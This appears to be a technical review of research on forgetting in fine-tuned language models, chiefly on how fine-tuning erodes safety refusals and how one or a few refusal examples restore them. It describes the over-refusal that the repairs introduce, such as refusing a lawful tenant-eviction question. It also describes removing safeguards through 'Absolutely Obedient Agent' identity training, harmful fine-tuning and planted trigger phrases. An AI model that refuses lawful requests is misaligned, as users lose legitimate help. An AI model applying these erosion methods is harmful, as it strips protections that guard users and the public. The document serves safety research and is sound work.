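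The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 had. Later steps moved in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undid the task alignment from Task 0. The stronger evidence for this is that moving the weights in the direction of those 150 steps reduced the error on Task 1 and sharply increased it on Task 0. The angles between the spaces can't establish it alone, because they are the same whether the weights move forwards or backwards.

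Their theory explains how a large change in a model's internal states could leave the old information intact. It treats a network as a stack of L linear layers, each of which adds something to its input:

X_l = X_(l−1) + W_l X_(l−1)

Suppose that fine-tuning changes a layer's weights W by ΔW, and that the change is at right angles to what the layer already produces, so that WᵀΔW = 0. The layer's original contribution is WX, and fine-tuning adds ΔWX. The overlap between them is

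(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

The addition therefore leaves the original signal intact, but later layers adapted to that signal alone may process the mixture incorrectly. These additions build up through the network. In a network of L layers, if no layer's weights are larger than δ and no change is larger than ε, the total shift in the output is at most Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) times the size of the input. Changing fewer layers lowers this limit.

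That suggested freezing the bottom layers, where the changes were closest to right angles, during Task 1. Freezing seven layers, and stopping once accuracy on Task 1 passed 99%, raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Other methods that used no old data reached at most 23% while learning Task 1 equally well. Mixing in 20% of the old questions reached 77%.

The freezing result supports the idea that the bottom layers matter, but it leaves more than half of the lost performance unexplained. The theory is also very simplified, since it treats transformers as linear when real ones are not. It also assumes that the changes are at right angles to the old signal, which already implies most of the conclusion that the old signal survives. The theory offers a possible mechanism, but the recovery on unseen questions is much better evidence that the knowledge was still there.

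### Facts that return without being retaught

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on an experiment in which forgotten facts returned without any retraining on old material. The researchers pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. They randomly split the possible answers to each question between the groups, so that people in A had, for example, birthplaces from one half of a list of cities and people in B had birthplaces from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

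Recall of the facts about A went through three phases, which Palit and colleagues call collapse, recovery and erosion. In a transformer with the usual components, recall dropped to 53% after 30 steps, climbed back to 93%, and then slowly declined to 75%. A never appeared in the training data again, so the recovery can only have come from knowledge the model still had after the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, and recall was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

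To explain this, they built a much smaller model that works as a lookup table. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which stands for the answer. The key of fact i is

k_i = √α μ + √(1−α) e_i

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, because questions about birthplaces all look alike, and e_i is a random direction specific to one fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h_i, then rescales it to a fixed length (normalisation). A second matrix turns the result into a score for every possible answer.

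**A shared push causes the collapse.** When the model learns a new fact b, gradient descent changes W₁, and this also moves the hidden state of every old fact a. If δ_b is the error signal for new fact b, and there are n new facts, the old state moves at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal. The approximation works because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. All the old states therefore move together, in the same direction and at about the same speed. The average error signal is large at first because all the new answers lie in one half of the list, so every new fact pushes the model towards that half.

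The shift hides old facts without changing the order of the answers within each half. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 8, the next best answer in its half scores 5, and the best answer in the other half scores 4. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in the other half, a wrong answer now wins by 9 to 8. The correct answer still outscores the others in its half, so removing the shift makes it win again. The small model behaved this way. At the bottom of the collapse, it still ranked the correct answer first within the correct half for 93% of the facts about A, although it recalled only 17% of those facts.

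**Normalisation withdraws the push.** Because the hidden state has a fixed length after rescaling, a larger shared shift leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Early in fine-tuning this helps the model, since the individual parts of the new facts' states still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in their way, so gradient descent reduces it. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the size s of the shift:

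ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

In this equation, d is the number of dimensions and σ is the size of the individual part. The term γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the inner bracket is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh is larger than sγ_ind and shrinks when it is smaller. At the start, γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so the shift grows. Soon the predictions move into the correct half and γ_sh falls to about zero. When γ_ind becomes positive, the shift begins to shrink. Without normalisation, the equation is ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to pull the shift back, and in that version of the model the old facts never returned.

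The collapse comes before the recovery because the model learns what the new facts have in common faster than it learns each fact. A single fact's error affects its own hidden state with a weight of 1/n, while the average error affects every state with a weight of α. In the simulations n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the average error had 64 times the weight.

**Changes to individual facts cause the erosion.** The total movement of an old hidden state splits exactly into two parts:

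h_a(t) − h_a(0) = √α ΔW₁μ + √(1−α) ΔW₁e_a

The part with μ is the same for every fact, and fine-tuning later reverses much of it. The part with e_a differs for each fact. It comes from small chance overlaps between old and new keys, and nothing in the equations reverses it. These changes accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors, and they gradually disturb the order of the answers within each half. In Palit and colleagues' view, only this slow loss should be called catastrophic forgetting.

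Researchers tested this account on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned answers or on real but obscure products and their manufacturers. At several points during fine-tuning, they calculated the change in each of 112 weight matrices since the start and subtracted the strongest direction of that change. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same size. The table entries show the percentage of old facts the model recalled, which was 87% before fine-tuning.

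| New facts | Step | No edit | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

The random edit had no effect in either case. The removed direction typically made up only about 15% of the squared size of the change in the weights, so a small part of that change was preventing recall of most of the lost facts. After 400 steps of training on real products, the edit also reduced recall of the new facts from 100% to 66%. But it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. When the unedited model had reached the same 66% on the new facts, it recalled 72% of the old ones, compared with 79% for the edited model.

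With real products, the old facts never came back through training alone. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at its maker, as a car's name hints at the carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and the model keeps it. This explanation fits their equation, but the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model.

Palit and colleagues' account probably doesn't fully explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw. The old and new people in Zheng's experiment had birthplaces, universities and employers from the same lists, and Palit and colleagues found that new answers spread over the whole list caused only slow forgetting. Some other shared change must have contributed, perhaps one connected with the question format, which the earlier model had learned in a separate stage. Palit and colleagues say only that the shift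 they describe may be one form of lost task alignment.

In one of their smaller experiments, they mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the small model's training and measured recall of the other 112. At the lowest point of the collapse, recall was 50% with the 16 facts mixed in and 17% without them. By the end of training, the difference was much smaller, at 62% and 54%. Reminders of a few old facts can counteract a shift that all the facts share, but they do little to repair damage specific to each fact.

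### Trying to predict reversibility

If spurious forgetting leaves a recognisable trace, a developer might be able to detect it without retraining anything. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes a reversibility score for this purpose:

R = α · A + β · similarity + γ · gradient norm

The quantity A measures how closely the model's outputs match the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity compares the model's internal activations with those of an earlier version, and the gradient norm is the size of the gradient on the old task. (Here α and γ are weights, unrelated to the quantities in Palit and colleagues' equations.) A second score combines R with the loss of alignment and the drop in performance. Wang's method classifies forgetting as spurious when both scores are above 0.6 and A is below 0.7. Wang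 reports that it identifies the type of forgetting correctly in 86.2% to 90.6% of cases.

The evidence for the score is weak. Wang says validation determined the three weights but doesn't give their values alongside the formula, and without them the threshold of 0.6 has no clear meaning. The reported error rates of 3.2% for false positives and 4.1% for false negatives would imply an accuracy of about 96% in a simple two-way classification, well above the stated range. Wang also defines true forgetting as a large change in internal activations, so including the similarity of those activations in the score makes the test partly circular. Wang gives two different ranges of model sizes, leaves placeholders for author names in several references, and says Zheng and colleagues found the change in the output layer, when they found it mainly in the bottom layers.

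The general idea is reasonable, and a good predictor would save a lot of retraining. To validate one, a researcher would have to score many damaged models before retraining them, then compare the scores with how much retraining each one needed, using models that never had the original training as a baseline.

### From facts to refusals

The best argument in the biography experiment is weaker when applied to refusals, because a refusal is a learned disposition rather than a stored fact. One person's birthday gives no information about another's, but an example of refusing to help with credit card fraud also teaches a model something about refusing to help with burglary. The model can already recognise both requests as harmful, so it may need to learn only one general response. If refusals return for kinds of harm that the retraining didn't cover, the model may have regained access to its old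 safety training, or it may have learned to refuse again and generalised from the new examples.

Zheng and colleagues' definition has the same problem. It requires retraining data that shares no knowledge with the task being tested, and refusal examples can't meet that condition. An intervention like Palit and colleagues' edit avoids the problem because it uses no refusal examples. But it needs a copy of the original weights, so it is more useful for finding out what fine-tuning did than for repairing a model whose original version is unavailable.

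The idea of a shared shift applies more easily to refusals. Harmful requests have a lot in common, including the chat format and whatever internal signal marks them as harmful. Nearly every answer in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset is helpful, so the training examples would push the model towards compliance. This could make compliant openings more likely than refusals for every harmful request at once, while leaving the mechanism that produces refusals mostly intact. That would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that refusal words still gain strength inside a model after harmless fine-tuning, but compliant words gain more. This explanation is still only a hypothesis, because Palit and colleagues studied only facts.

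Even if the hypothesis is right, there is little reason to expect refusals to return by themselves as fine-tuning continues. The old facts came back once the shared shift no longer helped the model with its new data. But a tendency to comply keeps helping as long as every training example contains a helpful answer, so refusals are more like the facts that stayed hidden during training on real products. Restoring refusals would require someone to add refusal examples or edit the weights.

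Jain and colleagues describe safety training as a wrapper around abilities from pretraining, which a developer can accidentally remove by fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The underlying abilities survived in their experiments, but they didn't test whether a removed wrapper leaves any trace. If refusal depends on a change as small as the 5 to 15 neurons in their counting models, a model that had completely lost its wrapper could quickly learn a new one.

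## What it takes to restore refusals after harmful and benign fine-tuning

Researchers have used fifty, ten, and even just one training example to restore refusals that fine-tuning had eroded in language models. These repairs took between ten and about 35 gradient steps, far fewer than the original safety training. The researchers did not look for the smallest number of steps needed, so these figures are upper limits on re-alignment cost.

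### Ten refusals after an identity change

Zheng and colleagues came to the idea of spurious forgetting partly through a safety experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They eroded the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study. In each example, the user addresses the model as AOA, short for Absolutely Obedient Agent, and makes a harmless request, such as for a joke about cats. The model replies that it is AOA and obeys. All ten examples fit in one batch, so ten epochs took ten gradient steps.

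To test the result, Zheng and colleagues put the same AOA phrase in front of harmful instructions from AdvBench, a list of 520, and counted the responses that failed to refuse. The rate rose from 0% to 99.8%. (This erosion is hard to classify as benign or harmful, because the text is harmless but its authors wrote it to break refusals.)

To repair the eroded model, they first had the original model respond to ten harmful instructions from a different source. It refused all ten, and they trained the eroded model on those refusals for ten epochs, with the same batch size and learning rate as before. The repair took ten steps, the same number as the erosion, and lowered the rate to 0.77%, or about four of the 520 instructions.

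The repair generalized well beyond its training examples. The ten instructions, as printed in the paper, don't contain the AOA phrase, yet the repaired model refused requests that did. The instructions cover topics such as false alibis and cheating in exams, while the test also includes requests about bombs and identity theft. This generalization is consistent with fine-tuning having only suppressed the original refusals, but also with the model having learned to refuse anew.

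The original model wrote the refusals, so they are responses its old weights made likely. Training on them pushes the eroded model back towards its old behaviour, including its stock phrases. An organisation that has only the eroded model couldn't produce these refusals.

At least one of the ten refusals is also a mistake. When asked how to evict a tenant legally, the original model declined to explain how to do it illegally. Training on that response teaches the model to refuse a lawful request. Zheng and colleagues' measure can't detect this problem because it counts only refusals of harmful instructions.

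In this case, preventing the damage worked about as well as repairing it. When Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom six layers during the identity training, the rate reached only 1.15%. When they froze only three, it still rose to 79.6%.

### One refusal after harmful, harmless and mixed data

Zhang and colleagues reduced the repair to a single example, a request for ways to bypass system security checks paired with a response that declines and recommends following security guidelines. They trained each eroded model on it for ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With one example, each epoch is one step, so this repair took ten steps, the same number as the repair with ten examples.

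Their main tests used the three models from their erosion results, with the same harmful pairs and harmless tasks (SQL Create, GSM8K and SAMSum), plus mixed sets that added 100 harmful pairs to each task. A classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark judged the responses to the 330 HEx-PHI requests. Each cell in this table shows the attack success rate after erosion, then the rate after repair, both in per cent.

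| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B (1.5 before erosion) | Mistral 7B (23.6 before erosion) | Qwen 2.5 7B (12.1 before erosion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| Database queries | 18.5 → 0.0 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 |
| School maths | 7.6 → 0.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
| Database queries + harmful | 96.7 → 0.0 | 98.2 → 17.0 | 99.4 → 10.3 |
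| School maths + harmful | 93.6 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 17.3 | 96.4 → 10.0 |
| Dialogue summaries + harmful | 99.1 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 17.0 | 99.1 → 10.6 |

The repair worked in every case, and no model lost more than 0.3 points on the task it had been learning. The final rate seems to depend on the model and the repair example, and very little on the fine-tuning that eroded the refusals. Qwen ended between 9.1% and 10.6% whether it started the repair at 14.5% or at 99.4%, and Mistral ended between 16.4% and 18.5%.

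Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the repair fail. In one test, the harmful data included the repair question with a helpful answer, and Llama's rate still fell from 95.8% to 0%. In another, they planted a trigger phrase that turned off the model's refusals. The repair example didn't contain the trigger, but it cut Llama's rate on triggered requests from 92.7% to 0% and Mistral's from 82.4% to 18.2%. The highest rate after repair in any of these attacks was 22.8%, for a Mistral model trained to add misleading text to the end of its harmful answers.

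Fine-tuning on more harmful data made no visible difference to the repair. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples, and the repair converged within ten epochs each time. It also did for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 after 100 harmful examples. On the three main models, the final rates after 500 and 1,000 harmful examples were within a point of those after 100.

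Their conclusion that the amount of harmful data doesn't affect the repair is stronger than the evidence allows. Llama 3.1 already answered 95.5% of the requests after 100 harmful examples, so 1,000 examples could raise the rate only slightly, to 99.4%. The extra data may have done further damage that the attack success rate was too close to 100% to reflect.

GPT-4.1 provides weaker evidence for one-example repair because OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples. Ten examples brought its rate back to 0%, from 12.4% after the database task and from 96.4% after harmful data. One example might have been enough, but the service didn't allow that test.

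These rates aren't directly comparable with Zheng and colleagues' results. The HarmBench classifier detects harmful content, while Zheng and colleagues counted failures to refuse, and a garbled or evasive response can be harmless without being a refusal. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a harmfulness judge and a refusal test gave conflicting results on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, more than one in ten. Their refusal test required a refusal phrase near the start of the response and, to exclude gibberish, text that was reasonably probable under the original model.

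### Choosing the single example

Zhang and colleagues found their example through a search. They collected 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, none of them from the test lists, and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. They then used bilevel optimisation, which solves one training problem inside another. The inner problem is the repair itself: start from the eroded model θ* and train it on the chosen candidates. Call the result θ(w), where w records which candidates are in use. The outer problem is to choose w so that this sum is as small as possible:

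D_harm(θ₀, θ(w)) + D_task(θ*, θ(w)) + λ‖w‖²

Here θ₀ is the original safe model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ. D_harm is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and D_task is small when it still performs the new task as the fine-tuned model did. The term with λ keeps the search stable.

The search therefore needs 256 candidates, the original model, harmful data and task data, so "one example" understates what the repair required. But Zhang and colleagues used the same example on different models and after different kinds of erosion, and others can now reuse it without repeating the search.

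Other single examples worked less well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 95.2%, and then tested repairs that each used one refusal from a different category. An example about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, one about hate and violence to 12.4%, one about personal financial advice to 15.2% and one about malware to 16.4%. The median across categories was 5.8%. Three general examples that named no particular kind of harm, such as "How can I cause damage?", lowered it to between 0% and 0.3%.

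Even the malware example undid more than four-fifths of the damage, so a one-example repair doesn't require the perfect example. But if at least 95% of responses must be safe, only five of the eleven category examples are enough on their own. The re-alignment cost is therefore one only with a good example. With randomly drawn examples, the re-alignment cost would vary, and an experimenter would need to repeat the repair with many draws and report the spread.

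Who wrote the refusal seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues tried examples from three public safety datasets and refusals by four other models. All left Llama 3.1 below 1% and Qwen at about 10% to 12%, while Mistral ended between 14.1% and 19.6%. This suggests that Zheng and colleagues could have done without the original model's own refusals. However, the answers listed for Mistral and Qwen in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper match two of the public datasets word for word. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves some doubt about which text produced which result.

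The oddest of these examples comes from Anthropic's HH dataset. The user asks to hear something bad, and the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. Although this reply isn't a refusal, training on it reduced the attack success rate of both Llama models to 0%. Perhaps the eroded models were so close to refusing that training on almost any unhelpful reply would have restored their refusals. Or perhaps they learned to say they didn't understand, which the HarmBench classifier would also count as safe. Lee and colleagues' refusal test could distinguish between these explanations.

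### Repaired models that were safer than the originals

All the repaired models in the table had lower attack success rates than before erosion. Of the 330 requests, the original Mistral answered 78, and the version repaired after harmful fine-tuning answered 54. The counts fell from 40 to 33 for Qwen and from 5 to 0 for Llama. Qwen's difference is small enough to be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for Mistral's. Qwen's difference recurs after every kind of erosion, but those comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same single measurement of the original model.

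If the repair had only lifted the suppression, each model should have returned to roughly its old rate. Mistral went past it, so some of the recovery is probably new learning from the example, and the attack success rate doesn't show how much.

Training the original models on the same example would be a useful control. If the original Mistral also drops from 23.6% to about 16%, the example has much the same effect with or without erosion. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test.

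Some of the extra safety could also be over-refusal. On Llama 2, the repair barely changed the scores on MMLU (45.78 before, 45.76 after) and MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, so the repaired model does not refuse everything. But neither test is designed to include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lee and colleagues checked for over-refusal with the harmless part of XSTest, a benchmark written for that purpose, and the same check would suit one-example repairs.

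The original model's safety also affects how hard the repair looks. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a different repair that resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their original values. It fully restored the safety of Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, but was less successful on two Llama 2 models that had given no harmful responses before fine-tuning. Returning to the starting level is a much stricter target for a model that started at 0% harmful responses than for one that started at 23.6%. Mistral would exceed a fixed limit of 10% after every one of Zhang and colleagues' repairs, but the original Mistral would exceed it too.

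### Repair after much more harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues repaired models only after harmless fine-tuning, but they varied the amount. They used the versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that they had given extra safety training, which all started at 0%. Ten safety examples returned the rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

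Guo and colleagues report using batches of eight and five epochs for recovery, which makes ten steps for ten examples and 35 steps for fifty. Full fine-tuning on the harmless data had taken 25 and 1,250 steps. The number of examples needed to restore refusals could be the same after both runs, even though the longer run used fifty times as much harmless data and its recovery used five times as many examples. Guo and colleagues don't report trying fewer than fifty examples after the longer run, or fewer than ten after the shorter one.

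The repair must have restored refusals while leaving most of the change from the harmless fine-tuning in place. If both stages used Adam, the repair's 35 steps at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ could move a weight by at most about 0.00035. The 1,250 steps of harmless fine-tuning, at 5 × 10⁻⁵, would have moved it by about 0.0018 if their directions were random and by up to 0.06 if they all moved it the same way.

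The repair didn't restore general ability either. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, the two Llama versions scored 31% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The repair raised the first score to 33% and left the second at 28%. Fifty examples therefore restored refusals in models that did little better than guessing on the exam. Either the mechanism behind refusals survived damage that ruined much else, or even a badly damaged model can learn to refuse quickly.

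In the versions that had received the larger safety supplement, the repair lowered scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

Guo and colleagues also recovered some refusals without any training, by starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, adding the phrase lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. They argue that the model's safety-related representations must have survived, because a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety.

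That argument is weaker than it seems, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got a rate of 2.1% from a similar opening in a base model with no safety training. Comparing the two Llama versions gives better evidence. The version with more safety training gained much more from the phrase, which would be surprising if harmless fine-tuning had erased that training. But that version was also less eroded to begin with, so this is only a hint.

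### Why the example count can't rank the two kinds of damage

Zhang and colleagues' table is the closest thing to a direct comparison of benign and harmful erosion, since the models, the judge and the repair are the same throughout. It still can't show which kind is deeper. Repair with one example cut Llama's attack success by 95.5 percentage points after harmful fine-tuning and by 7.6 after fine-tuning on school maths, but there were only 7.6 points to remove after the maths, so the difference doesn't mean harmful erosion is easier to reverse.

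The two kinds of damage may also differ in depth even though one example repaired both. Repair by training needs at least one example, so the count has a floor and can't distinguish slight damage from the deepest damage one example can repair. With invented numbers, a model might need two steps on the example to recover from fine-tuning on harmless data and nine to recover from fine-tuning on harmful data. Ten steps would repair either, and the re-alignment cost would be one example in both cases, although the damage from harmful data took more than four times as many steps to repair.

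Savings can't distinguish the two eroded models, because both needed one example, the minimum possible. If a never-taught reference needed ten examples, savings would be 90% for both models, and if it needed one, savings would be zero for both. Zheng, Guo, Zhang and their colleagues didn't report repairing a never-taught reference, so the actual savings can't be calculated.

Re-alignment cost can be zero when the damage is slight. Qwen gave safe responses to 87.9% of the requests before it was fine-tuned on school maths and to 85.5% afterwards. With a threshold of 85%, the fine-tuned model passes before any repair begins.

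The models also started their repairs from very different attack success rates. Two of the starting rates in Zhang and colleagues' data happen to be close. Mistral's rate was 45.2% after training on dialogue summaries and 45.5% after training that planted a trigger phrase, when tested on requests without the trigger. Repair lowered these rates to 18.5% and 15.5%, a difference of ten requests out of 330, which could be chance. The two models were not equally unsafe before repair, however, because adding the trigger raised the second model's rate to 82.4%.

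There appears to be no published study that counts the training steps needed to reach a fixed refusal threshold after both benign and harmful fine-tuning, starting from the same level of damage. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* comes near this by mixing 0, 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful questions into the fine-tuning data, but it repairs the model by restoring old weights, so there are no relearning steps to count. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares re-alignment methods by how far they lower an unsafety score, and finds that the recovery is often only partial.

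### The missing experiment

Such an experiment looks feasible, because existing recipes already bring one model to similar levels of damage. Guo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 73.6% with 100 harmless examples from Dolly. *RefusalGuard* reports 72% to 79% for the same model after just ten harmful examples. These results come from different test lists and training methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA), so a new experiment would have to use the same ones for both kinds of data. It could run as follows:

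1. Fine-tune copies of one safety-trained model on harmless data and on harmful data, saving each copy often. Pick pairs of saved copies with equal attack success rates, for instance 30%, 50% and 70%, and check that they also match on a second test list.
2. Measure the re-alignment cost of these copies and of a never-taught reference in steps, using the same randomly drawn refusals and the same helpful answers for all of them. Repeat this with many different draws.
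3. Set the learning rate low enough that even the fastest model needs ten or more steps.
4. Give the uneroded model the same repair, to see what the examples add by themselves.

Even if both models had the same attack success rate, the weights of the one trained on harmless data would probably have moved further, because harmful data usually reaches a given rate in fewer steps. The experimenter should also measure that distance and check whether it predicts the re-alignment cost better than the type of data does.

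If models fine-tuned on harmful data took longer to recover than models fine-tuned on benign data at every matched attack success rate, harmful fine-tuning would do damage that the rate doesn't capture. If both took equally long, the higher rates after harmful fine-tuning would probably mean only that it does more of the same kind of damage. Both conclusions depend on the reference model, which was never taught to refuse, taking clearly longer than either.

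## Why a single refusal example can be enough

One refusal example can repair a model that was answering nearly every harmful request. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient of a refusal example. They found that it changes the weights in only a few directions, and that these directions are much the same for different refusal examples.

### The gradient of one refusal

For every weight matrix in a model, the gradient is another matrix of the same size. Each entry gives the rate at which the error on the example changes as one weight changes. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, the gradient is

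g = ∇ℓ(θ, x, y)

where θ stands for the weights and ℓ is the error, which is low when the model already gives the refusal a high probability.

A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern detects one direction v in the layer's input and moves the output along one direction u. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength, and the strongest pattern comes first. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can contain up to 4,096 patterns. If a few of them account for nearly all of the matrix, it is close to low rank.

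Zhang and colleagues measured this with the cumulative energy ratio, the share of the gradient's squared size that the k strongest patterns hold:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (the sum of all the σ²)

| Directions kept | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
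| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Llama 3.1, 20 directions hold 92% of the gradient, although they are only about half a per cent of the 4,096 possible.

It is unclear how much the low rank of these gradients has to do with safety. Each token adds at most one pattern to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a 40-token example can't produce more than 40 patterns, whatever its content. Zhang and colleagues write that safety gradients have the highest ratios, but they don't show any other kind of gradient for comparison. The figures also don't quite fit a single short example. Llama 2's ratio is still 0.99 at 1,000 directions, but for any text under 1,000 tokens it should have reached exactly 1 by then. Perhaps the figures come from a larger batch, which would make the low rank more impressive.

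The second finding matters more for one-example repair. Zhang and colleagues compared the directions u from a single refusal with the directions ū from the average gradient over their whole safety set:

φ = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / (the smaller of the two numbers of directions)

The columns of U and Ū are the two sets of directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap φ is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space the larger one spans, and 0 if the two are at right angles. For three general refusals, φ ranged from 0.75 on Llama 2 to 0.94 on Qwen. One refusal therefore seems to push the weights in nearly the same directions as the whole set.

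Zhang and colleagues don't state how many directions they used to calculate the overlap of 0.85, so it's hard to tell how impressive that figure is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random sets of 20 directions overlap by about 0.005, but a random set of 20 overlaps with a random set of 3,500 by about 0.85. The measure also ignores sign, so an example of complying with a harmful request could score as high as a refusal. They describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, but give no figure. They also don't report the overlap for narrower examples, such as the malware refusal that repaired Llama 2 less well. If overlap explains the repair, that example should have a lower score.

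A more direct test was to edit the weights with only the strongest patterns:

θ_new = θ − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ)

This is one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η and an adjustable strength α, except that it keeps only k patterns in each matrix. According to the main text, 20 patterns were enough to restore safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning, though an appendix describes nearly complete recovery at 50. The correction is compact, since 20 patterns take about 1% as many numbers as the full matrix.

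The strength, α, had to be right, though. On a Llama 2 model whose safety training had been eroded by fine-tuning on database queries and harmful examples, the attack success rate stayed fairly high until α passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests too. The directions that restore refusals of harmful requests thus also make the model more likely to refuse in general.

### What the convergence theorem proves

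Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem about speed. Let L be the error on the safety data, and L* the lowest error that training can reach. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Near the current weights, a matrix H bounds the curvature of L (how fast the gradient changes as the weights move). The largest eigenvalue of H is at most ℓ. Its effective rank, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most r.
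2. The error satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*) for some μ > 0. This rules out plateaus, where the error is still high but the gradient has almost vanished.

If the learning rate η is at most 1/(ℓr), each step of gradient descent then shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor:

L(next) − L* ≤ (1 − μη)(L(now) − L*)

The number of steps needed to come within ε of the lowest error is

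t = O(r · (ℓ/μ) · log((L(start) − L*)/ε))

The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula, and the starting error appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose each step removes 30% of the remaining error. Reducing the error from 4 to 0.1 takes 11 steps, and reducing it from 8 to 0.1 takes 13. This weak dependence on the starting error would fit the finding that more harmful data made little difference to the repair, as long as the harmful data raised the starting error without changing ℓ, μ or r.

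The proof doesn't need low rank, however. It uses ℓr‖g‖² as an upper limit on gᵀHg, where g is the gradient. But ℓ is by definition the largest eigenvalue H can have, so gᵀHg is at most ℓ‖g‖². With that tighter limit, r disappears and the theorem's bound becomes (ℓ/μ) · log((L(start) − L*)/ε), a standard result that holds for any rank. So the theorem doesn't show that low rank makes the repair fast. The measured gradients are also poor evidence for the first assumption, because a gradient with few patterns doesn't imply curvature in few directions.

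Independence from model size is also partly an assumption, since ℓ and μ could both change as models grow. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate either, so the theorem is equally compatible with ten steps and ten thousand. It concerns only the error on the refusals used for training, so it doesn't show whether the model will refuse other requests. Most importantly, neither assumption requires earlier safety training, so a model that never had any converges at the same kind of rate if the assumptions hold for it.

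### Two readings of a cheap repair

On the first reading, fine-tuning only suppressed the refusal mechanism, and a single refusal example reactivates it. A model that never had safety training has no such mechanism, so the same example should have much less effect. That model should need many more examples or steps to learn to refuse, so the savings measured against it should be large.

On the second reading, refusing is a simple behaviour that any capable model learns quickly. Pretraining has already taught the model to recognise harmful requests and to write polite refusals, and one example is enough to connect the two. A model that never had safety training should then need about as little repair as one whose safety training was eroded. Savings would be close to zero, and needing so little repair would be very weak evidence that the original safety training survived.

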